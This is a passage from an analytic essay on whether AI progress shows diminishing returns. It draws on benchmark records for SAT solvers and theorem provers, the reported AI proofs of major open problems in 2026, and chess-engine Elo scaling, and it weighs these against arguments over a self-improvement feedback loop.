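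In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tried to separate progress in algorithms from progress in hardware. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor, and three solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. They also ran each solver on the computer of its own period. Every solver got the same 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each formula. The table gives the number of formulas solved.

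| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of about 94 formulas on the old computer, and the old solvers solved an average of 80 on the new one. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

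The table also shows that old solvers on the old computer solved about 53 formulas on average. New hardware alone added 27, new software alone added 41, and the two together added 138. The choice of test probably explains some of the combined gain. The formulas came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and the people who compiled the set favoured those of middling difficulty, so many may have been slightly too hard to solve with either improvement alone. Still, faster chips can't account for all of the progress.

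Fichte and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other formulas, or to old solvers they could not find. They left out some of the more recent competition formulas because they were too large for the 1999 machine. They tested only solvers that run one step at a time, since parallel computing was scarce in 1999, so their comparison misses some of the improvement in hardware. They couldn't explain why MapleSat, which won the 2019 competition, did so badly on the old computer, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

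The experiment also included several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods, so they give the cleanest comparison of methods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. When a separate program simplified the formulas first, they solved 45 and 104. Clause learning was a very large improvement, though simplification alone could have produced much of the gain.

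Later progress was uneven. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, reran the top, middle and bottom solvers from each SAT competition from 2016 to 2020 on the same hardware and the same 400 formulas, taken from the 2020 competition. The best solvers of 2016, 2017 and 2018 performed about equally well. Then the middle solver of 2019 beat every earlier winner, and the middle solver of 2020 nearly matched the winner of 2019. Somebody who plotted these results in 2018 would have seen a plateau and might well have blamed the exponential difficulty of SAT. The 2020 winner, Kissat, improved on its predecessors almost entirely through good engineering, in the form of more efficient data structures and algorithms.

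### First-order provers in competition

First-order provers tackle harder problems than SAT solvers because they must also handle statements about "every" and "some". The AI Index tracked their performance from 1997 to 2020 on TPTP, a library of more than 23,000 test problems. The share of problems solved rose throughout, with noticeable progress from 2008 to 2013. After 2015 it rose more slowly, and there were no breakthroughs. Some of the earlier gains were easy ones, made when provers were first extended to a new type of problem.

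This is close to the pattern Walsh described, in which early gains are easy and later ones are hard. But the analysis has no figures for research effort or computing power, so it can't establish diminishing returns. The measure also makes the provers look better than they are, because it counts a problem as solved if any prover solves it, and on a fixed set of problems such a score can't fall.

The annual CADE ATP System Competition (CASC) compares old and new programs directly. The organisers enter the previous year's winners alongside the new provers. According to Sutcliffe and Urban's *CASC-25*, they also enter a 2009 version of Prover9 as a fixed point for judging progress. In the 2025 results that TPTP published, the previous winner, Vampire 4.9, solved 466 of the 500 first-order problems, far more than the 119 that Prover9 solved. The new version of Vampire solved slightly fewer than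 the old one, at 455.

According to TPTP, Otter, the fixed point of that period, solved 14 of 70 problems in the 2003 competition. The best prover, again a version of Vampire, solved 57, and a higher-numbered version solved 56. In both years the best prover solved about four times as many problems as the fixed point. The similar ratios don't show that provers stood still in between, because the later fixed point, Prover9, is Otter's successor and the organisers choose problems to suit the provers of the day. CASC scores are therefore a poor way to compare different years, though they are good for comparing programs within a year.

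Vampire won every division again in July 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). But it may already have been using a model trained on data by then. A log of one of its competition runs, published by TPTP (2026), includes a file name that suggests such a model.

### A plateau in the Mizar library

The Mizar Mathematical Library is a collection of mathematics written in a formal language so that a computer can check it. It is a more consistent benchmark than CASC because researchers have used the same version, with nearly 58,000 theorems, since 2013. In the easier form of the test, a prover receives a theorem and the facts that the human proof used, and has to find a proof from them.

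*Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (Jakubův, Janota and Urban, 2024) reports that in 2003 the best provers could do this for about 40% of an earlier version of the library. Ten years later, Kaliszyk and Urban reported that a tuned version of the prover E solved 35% in a test with a 20-second limit, and that E and Vampire together solved 40%. A newer version of Vampire reached 48% alone, but with 300 seconds for each theorem. After another ten years, *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) found that E solved 38.2% on its standard settings.

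These figures are the best evidence for premise 2 in the history of provers. They aren't quite comparable, because the 2013 version of E had strategies tuned partly on Mizar problems and the 2023 version ran without them. Even so, two decades of work on hand-designed search had changed the scores rather little. In the same 2023 experiment, ENIGMA, which is E with a guide trained on earlier proofs, solved 59.7% of the same theorems. A prover could therefore solve many of the theorems that E had missed by searching in a better order.

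Learning also had diminishing returns. In 2013 Kaliszyk and Urban trained a program on a library's existing proofs to pick out useful facts, ran the provers with its choices, and trained it again on the enlarged collection of proofs. After the initial run, successive passes added 1,677, 1,370, 710, 411 and 155 theorems. This feedback loop clearly illustrates the skeptics' point, because its gains were running out with about 56% of the library's theorems proved.

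But the limit was specific to that loop. By 2021 newer learning methods had helped raise the total to 75.5%. In 2024 Jakubův and colleagues tried cvc5, a different type of prover that substitutes particular objects into general statements and checks whether the results contradict each other. It proved 3,021 of the 14,163 theorems that no earlier attempt had proved, which raised the total to 80.7%. Unmodified cvc5 proved about half of those 3,021, and most of the rest came from an automatic search for better settings and from rewriting the problems. These totals count every theorem that any prover has proved, so they measure the progress of the whole field more than that of any one program.

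### Speed, size and mathematical interest

People can look at this record and reach opposite verdicts because they measure different things.

Progress looks greatest when measured by speed on fixed problems. The clearest figures come from integer programming, an NP-hard problem related to SAT, in which the goal is to find the best whole-number solution to a set of linear constraints. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a comparison of commercial solvers on 1,892 such problems. On fixed hardware, the solvers became twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of more than half a million times. Hardware improved about 1,500 times over the same period. The head of a solver company carried out the comparison and had an incentive to find progress. The paper also cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace of several fields, including SAT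 solving. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, but considered these estimates optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure fast-moving fields.

The same progress can look tiny when measured by the size of the largest solvable problem. Where running time doubles with each variable, a speed-up of half a million times adds only 19 variables. More computing time can also add little to the number of problems solved. On a set of hard Mizar problems, E solved only 11% more when Jakubův and colleagues gave it ten times as long. If that rate held, doubling the number solved would take about four million times as long. On the same problems, though, cvc5 solved almost 50% more with ten times as long, and at that rate doubling its total would take only about fifty times as long. How steeply the time needed rises therefore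 depends on the method. It also depends on the family of problems, since competition formulas have grown too large for the computers of 1999 while pigeonhole formulas remain hard for resolution.

The old provers did worst when measured by the mathematical interest of what they proved. The Logic Theorist found a shorter proof of one theorem than Whitehead and Russell had, which delighted Russell, but *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish it because the theorem was elementary. The Robbins conjecture was an open question when a prover settled it, but provers settled few others afterward. The theorems in the Mizar library all have human proofs already, so a prover could score 100% there without settling a single open conjecture. Longer proofs do not always establish more interesting theorems, either. Among the proofs found with learned guidance in the 2023 Mizar work, one takes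 83 steps to show that there is always a larger prime, and another takes 619 to establish a fact about the inverse secant function.

Skeptics are right that few famous theorems have been proved by theorem provers, at least by those that did not learn from data. But counting famous theorems can miss steady improvement, because a prover that gets ten times faster every decade still gets no credit for an open problem until it solves it. Speed also shows the progress made before then, and estimates of the returns to research in SAT solving are based on it.

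## Provers that train on their own proofs, and the AI proofs of 2026

Hand-designed provers are a poor test of the objection in one respect, because proving theorems did not make them better at proving. They had no feedback loop that could speed up or slow down. Provers that train on their own proofs have such a loop, since each round of proofs becomes training material for the next.

### Expert iteration

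The usual loop is expert iteration, which came to theorem proving from game programs. It needs a language model that can write proofs, a proof assistant such as Lean, and a large stock of formal statements, which need not come with proofs. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The model tries to prove each statement, once or several times.
2. The proof assistant checks every attempt.
3. The program discards the failures and adds the correct proofs to its training data.
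4. It trains the model on the enlarged data and returns to step 1.

The check in step 2 ensures that the model never learns from a wrong proof. A chatbot trained on its own unchecked essays could learn the errors in them.

The loop stalls when the remaining statements are too hard. If the model has a chance p of proving a statement in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, 64 attempts produce a proof about 47% of the time, and the model can then learn from it. When p is one in a million, 64 attempts produce a proof about 0.006% of the time. If only a thousand statements of that kind are left, a round of 64 attempts at each has a 94% chance of producing no new proof. The next round then starts with the same model and data, and will probably fail too. Statements that the model proves every time don't help much either, since it has little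 left to learn from them.

The loop that Kaliszyk and Urban ran on a fixed library in 2013 stalled in much the same way. A Go program that plays against itself avoids the problem, because its opponent is always as good as it is. A prover has no opponent, as Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. When a statement is too hard, nothing in the setup supplies an easier one to try first.

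### A curriculum of statements

Polu and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tried to make up for the missing opponent with statements of widely varying difficulty. They trained a model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on web pages, mathematical writing and the human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library. To prove a statement, the model suggested eight possible next steps and Lean carried out the valid ones. The program then did the same with whatever remained to be proved, up to 512 times. The model also estimated how long the rest of each proof would be, so the program could work on the most promising line first.

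They began with about 25,000 mathlib theorems and attempted each one once per round. Over eight rounds, the share of other mathlib theorems, kept out of training, that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Every round used the same amount of computing, but the returns diminished. The gains followed a logarithmic curve, with each doubling of the total computing adding about two percentage points. Had the curve continued, the next 6.3 points would have taken another 72 rounds.

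Extra attempts without any learning also had diminishing returns. The initial model proved 56.3% of the held-out theorems with one attempt at each, 66.3% with eight and 72.0% with 64. The first eightfold increase added 10 percentage points and the second added 5.7. Polu and colleagues estimated that expert iteration still improved considerably faster than the initial model would have if the same total computing had gone into more attempts.

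Through this loop, a model could also learn to solve problems that were out of reach at the start. To test this, the team generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at depths from zero to six. They gave the model proofs of only 100 other inequalities, all easy. By the end, it had proved six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth. Without retraining between rounds, the initial model proved none of them. Six is few, but the result shows that a model can learn enough from easier problems to solve some that it could not solve through more attempts alone.

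The method worked less well on competition problems. The team translated 327 textbook and contest problems into Lean by hand and added them to the loop, which proved only 100 of them. They suspected that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. They then tested the model on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each of the 244 test problems. The share it proved rose from 33.6% to 36.6%, or about seven more problems. The full run took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, then a powerful graphics processor, and the models could seldom combine more than two or three non-trivial steps. In 2022 a skeptic could reasonably have cited this as another case where a lot of effort produced small gains.

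### Provers that invent their own problems

Polu and colleagues thought that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating the right statements. In STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, a language model generates the statements. As the conjecturer, the model proposes new theorems, and as the prover, it tries to prove these and the original training theorems. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), a paper on another prover, STP's prover learns by expert iteration. Training also pushes the conjecturer towards statements that the current prover can only just prove.

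STP addresses the stall directly by aiming for conjectures that the prover seldom proves, where p is low but successes still occur. A conjecture that the prover always proves is too easy to teach it much, and one that it never proves may be too hard or false. As the prover improves, borderline conjectures become easy and the conjecturer has to find harder ones, so the supply of useful problems need not run out, as it does with a fixed library. An earlier system, Minimo, used a similar loop to train a prover from scratch.

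Such a loop may still stop improving. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) says that STP offers a way past the plateau many systems reach when they exhaust their training data, but also points out two weaknesses. The conjectures tend to bunch around certain topics even when the model starts from varied examples, and training can become unstable because the data keep changing. Better engineering might fix both. Statements can also be just barely provable yet worthless, like an identity with one more pointless layer of algebra, and it's less clear that better engineering would fix this. A prover could work through harder and harder statements of this kind without getting closer to a theorem anybody wants. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) studies mathematically when a conjecturer and a prover can enlarge the set of provable theorems, and notes that earlier theory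 dealt mostly with games between opponents.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relies on about a million problems that people wrote. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated these problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, roughly 245,000 times as many as Polu's team had translated by hand. Many statements could be mistranslated and still be useful, because Lean can check a proof whether or not the statement matches the original problem. AlphaProof then learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, in this case finding a proof that Lean accepts.

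For especially hard problems, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem and learns from them while it is still working on the original, as Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* explains. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion program, AlphaGeometry, solved a fourth. Nature Asia (2025) reports that their combined score was equivalent to a silver medallist's. Reaching that score took several days of computing, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while the contestants had nine hours.

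AlphaProof overcame the shortage of statements that had held back the 2022 training loop. But we can't tell from its olympiad score whether returns to computing had improved, because AlphaProof also had a different design and used a lot of computing on each hard problem.

### General models and open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions. In May 2026, a team that included several AlphaProof researchers presented an agent that worked on open problems. It proposes proof strategies with a language model and checks each step in Lean. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that the agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

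The most famous results of 2026 came from general-purpose language models. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős got slightly more than n pairs by arranging the points in a grid. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements that reach n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With these arrangements, the number of pairs per point rises by about 1% each time the number of points doubles.

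OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, thought that a person would have needed an unlikely combination of qualities to find it: the patience to work on the problem for a long time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving the question into number theory, and a command of some rather specialised theory in that field.

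By July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a function moves the points of a space according to polynomial formulas and changes all volumes by the same factor, then another polynomial function will undo it. A counterexample is a list of polynomials, so people can check it by algebra.

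In August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, found by an internal version of its next major model, Astra. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the output needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each.

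It is hard to tell how much of this was due to a better model. The critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had no control group, and Alpöge soon supplied a rough one. He gave the ten problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within a day. Apparently people could have had some of these theorems sooner if they had asked a model for them. But only a month earlier, the computer scientist Henry Yuen had tried the older GPT-5.5 on one of the ten, a problem in quantum computing, and it had made little progress. Astra's proof began where Yuen's own 2016 paper had left off.

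### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations has the most detailed published account. The Millennium problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force.

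The company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It used a model whose training had started only on 28 August. Researchers set up groups of agents, copies of the model that could run code, read stored web pages and message one another. They gave these groups all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, the corresponding question for a fluid with no viscosity and no external force, in about 50 hours.

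This persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the new solution and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, another OpenAI program, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. They also replaced the model partway through with a version that had more training. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

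Humans devised much of the strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers into solutions that blow up. Their method required an external force that was not smooth, so it did not meet the conditions of the prize. The agents found a version in which the force stays smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

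Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that, in this case, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge also showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs.

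### From local smoothing to the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released a far larger batch of results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, while the Romanian report *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* counts 372 important problems.

On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported three further results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Christopher Sogge proposed that conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it holds that waves can focus extremely sharply but only for a short time. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which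 concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. People had not proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture until 2025. OpenAI had the local smoothing proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026).

The remaining result concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The model proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, using an approach that the mathematician Tadeusz Bałaban had developed. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five outside experts, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined it. In November the committee accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. The proof settled half of a Millennium problem. The other half, still open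 in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has more than zero mass.

The Riemann hypothesis was settled the same month. It states that the "interesting" zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and it determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. In August Anthropic had reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it. During the attempt, however, Claude raised the proven share of those zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone.

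Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. In his statement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he steered the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Neither his account nor the news reports state how much computing was used.

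The proof is a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. They had run several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody yet fully understands the argument, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits he has not mastered all of it.

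### Had machine proving reached a limit?

These results show that machine proving had not stalled. They also surprised well-informed people. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 as a date for solving the Riemann hypothesis.

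Skeptics could object that AI companies try hundreds of problems and publicise the ones that turn out to be easy for machines. This was a serious objection to the summer's results, since OpenAI chose its ten problems for publication after seeing which ones Astra could solve. It is much less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that people had named this problem for decades as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody selected it afterwards for being easy.

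Another reply is that the models of 2026 are not narrow systems, so their success doesn't change the record of narrow systems. That is true, but their success does undermine the forecast that skeptics draw from that record. The hand-designed provers improved slowly for decades, and the expert iteration of 2022 gained seven competition problems with 2,000 days of computing. Anyone who had extrapolated from either would have been badly wrong about 2026, because researchers changed the kind of system. Premise 2 is much stronger as a description of how a given method yields smaller gains over time than as a prediction of what the next method will do.

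### The part that people played

None of this shows machines improving themselves without people. In expert iteration, a model helps produce a better successor, because its proofs become the successor's training data. But people designed the loop, and the model can't alter it. The 2022 loop produced better provers, but its ninth model was no better than its first at inventing training methods, because that was never part of its task. When the loop ran short of suitable statements, researchers built new systems to fix the problem.

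People also played a large part in finding the proofs. OpenAI's agents could divide up work and criticise one another's ideas, but researchers decided which problem to pursue, which groups should share results and when to bring in a stronger model. OpenAI trained that stronger model, and nothing in the company's account suggests that the agents working on Navier–Stokes helped train it. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before Claude overtook him. The unit distance result is the best example of a model working alone, since OpenAI gave its model an open problem and received a proof. Even there, solving the problem didn't make the model better at solving the next one.

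### What a proof costs

It is also unclear whether the returns to each unit of computing rose, because the number of theorems proved per month and the amount of computing that companies were willing to devote to them both increased.

A skeptic could cite the published figures on cost and effort. Astra's ten solutions cost about $200 each, while Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars, more than 10,000 times as much. The two fluid problems are a closer comparison. If all the agents ran from beginning to end, the problem without viscosity took at most about 5,000 agent-hours and Navier–Stokes about 880,000, even though the Navier–Stokes agents could build on the first solution. One step up in difficulty therefore took over 150 times as much work. OpenAI's agents also produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. More than half of those tokens went to problems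 other than Navier–Stokes, but the company announced only one other solution from the effort.

But a harder problem should cost more to solve, even if costs are falling for problems of any given difficulty. In 2016 Yuen could not prove the result he wanted after a long struggle, and in July 2026 GPT-5.5 couldn't either. A month later Astra proved it, probably for a few hundred dollars of output. At least on that problem, a newer model did far more with modest resources. The price excludes failed attempts and the cost of developing Astra, as thezvi notes, and a company that spent a hundred times as much on training to make each proof ten times cheaper might still spend more overall.

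To measure the returns, someone would have to give successive models the same problems and the same budget, and also count the cost of training each model. OpenAI did part of this for the unit distance problem when it measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computing. Alpöge's rerun of the Astra problems is a cruder test, but it covers more problems. An existing model solved half of them in a day, so the improvement from one model to the next was probably smaller than the ten new theorems made it look.

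## Chess, Go and commercial AI products

Game programs allow a more direct test of premise 2 than theorem provers do. Researchers can find out which of two programs is better by having them play each other, and they often know how much computing each one used. The chess record covers more than sixty years, but people draw opposite conclusions from it, mostly because they measure progress in different units.

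### Felten's chart

Felten's case against Good relies on a chart in his Princeton CITP post that plots the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to about 2017. The programs gained about 50 points a year throughout. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64% against the lower-rated opponent. Felten writes that the algorithms improved exponentially, as computing power did, yet the ratings rose only linearly.

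He puts the growth of computing power at 60% a year, so 50 points a year comes to about 245 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found almost the same figure in much more detailed records. They collected data on chess, Go and three practical fields, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The line's slope is the gain that came with each tenfold increase in computing power.

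| Field | Data points | Gain with ten times the computing | Variation that computing explains | Yearly growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

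If each tenfold increase in computing brings only a fixed gain, returns diminish steeply. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a chess program needs 10,000 times the computing to gain 968 points. The combinatorial explosion is a large part of the reason. If each side always has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. So premise 1 does help explain premise 2 in chess.

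Better software can slow the growth in the number of positions a program must search, though. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the leading chess program, reports that version 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as version 17 to search 49 moves deep. Version 17 needs only about 11% fewer branches per move on average to produce this difference, because the savings multiply at every move. It may overlook something in the branches it skips, but it is still the stronger player.

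Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power and the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms. I doubt anyone can separate the two this way, because computers and software improved together, and a line fitted to computing alone also includes gains from software. Their measure of computing power for chess is the number of positions a program examines per second, which a good programmer can raise on the same computer. They also cite a study finding that a modern program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later and needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

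### Elo points and doublings

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured Stockfish's progress by how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They converted a gain of E Elo points into a speed-up of e^(E/143), so a gain of 99 points doubles the speed, and a gain of 990 points equals ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand.

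By this measure, Stockfish became about 55% more efficient each year between 2013 and 2024, which is equivalent to gaining about 63 Elo points a year. The same progress would be roughly a straight line on a graph of ratings and roughly an exponential curve on a graph of efficiency.

Felten had already heard this objection from his readers. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he describes an alternative rating, "ExpElo", which is the exponential of the Elo rating. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and ExpElo makes the same predictions from the ratio. He grants that anyone can rescale a straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse, and that the choice must depend on which measure is more natural. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into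 classes 200 points wide.

This shows that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that going from 3400 to 3600 takes as much additional intelligence as going from 1000 to 1200. One reader told Felten that any numerical scale is arbitrary, because all we have is an ordering of players from worse to better. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate of an image recognition program. But error rates have the same problem, because a fall from 2% to 1% is both an improvement of one percentage point and a halving.

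The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. It makes a partial exception for games, because Elo ratings can be converted into playing strength, a scale on which doubling your strength doubles your odds of beating any given opponent. On this scale, the 242 Elo points that come with ten times the computing multiply a program's strength by about four. Strength still grows more slowly than computing, so returns diminish, but exponential growth in computing produces exponential growth in strength. The essay doubts that even playing strength captures how good a player is. Chess programs never lose to people, but mostly because they avoid clear mistakes, and we might hesitate to call them millions of times better at chess.

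The formula also oversimplifies efficiency. The figure of 143 matches Stockfish's data for games in which each player has about a minute. For ten-second games, the matching figure is about 210, so doubling the speed would add about 146 points instead of 99. The same advantage in thinking time therefore adds fewer points when the program already has longer to think, which supports the skeptics' case.

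The formula also fits large improvements badly. In the one-minute games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 with one set of openings and 72 points stronger with another. The formula converts these gaps into speed-ups of about 3.1 and 1.7 times. But when the testers gave Stockfish 14 extra time, it needed about 16 times as long to draw level, and about six times as long in ten-second games. The growth rate of 55% a year is therefore rough and may well be too low.

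### Which scale matters for self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the results of Thompson and colleagues to argue that exponential growth in computing has led, at best, to linear growth in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing to grow faster than exponentially. He invites anyone who dislikes these measures to propose others that show a consistent exponential increase, and says nobody has yet proposed a plausible one. He also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

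I think he is right about the transistors, but that only shows that counting them is a bad way to measure intelligence, not that Elo is a good one. He also asked for a measure that rises exponentially, and Stockfish's efficiency is one, at least for chess. He could fairly answer that efficiency at chess isn't intelligence, but the same objection applies to Elo ratings.

We can choose a scale for measuring progress in a feedback loop without defining intelligence. The scale should reflect how much each round of improvement adds to the resources available for the next. Efficiency does this directly, because an AI company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers and put them all to work on the next version. It can't use Elo points that way. Measured by efficiency, progress in chess has been rapid and sustained.

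This doesn't show that an explosion will happen. Research effort grew along with efficiency. The number of test games that volunteers' computers ran for Stockfish rose by about 23% a year, and Erdil and colleagues estimate that doubling the cumulative effort produced only about 0.8 of a doubling in efficiency. Improvements to Stockfish also did little to speed up the people working on it. And Felten was asking a slightly different question, about how much better a more intelligent machine would be at designing machines. Twice as many copies of a mediocre researcher may not be able to do what one brilliant researcher can. If so, efficiency overstates the gain from each round of self-improvement.

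### How close programs are to perfect chess

Felten expected the straight line to end soon anyway, because nobody can play better than perfectly. If Alice makes a suboptimal move 1% of the time and plays fifty moves a game, she errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, whom Felten calls God, she would do as well as God in the half of the games she played without an error. Even if she lost all the others, she would score at least 25%, so her rating could be at most about 200 points below God's. The computer scientist Ken Regan's research on error rates suggested a rating for God of around 3600. The best program on Felten's chart was rated about 3400, so in January 2018 Felten predicted that ratings would flatten within a few years.

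Stockfish's ratings have kept rising so far, at least in its developers' own tests. Thompson and colleagues give Stockfish 13 a rating of 3547 in July 2021. According to their release notes, versions 16, 17, 18 and 19 gained up to 50, 46, 46 and 44 points respectively over the version before. Version 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026).

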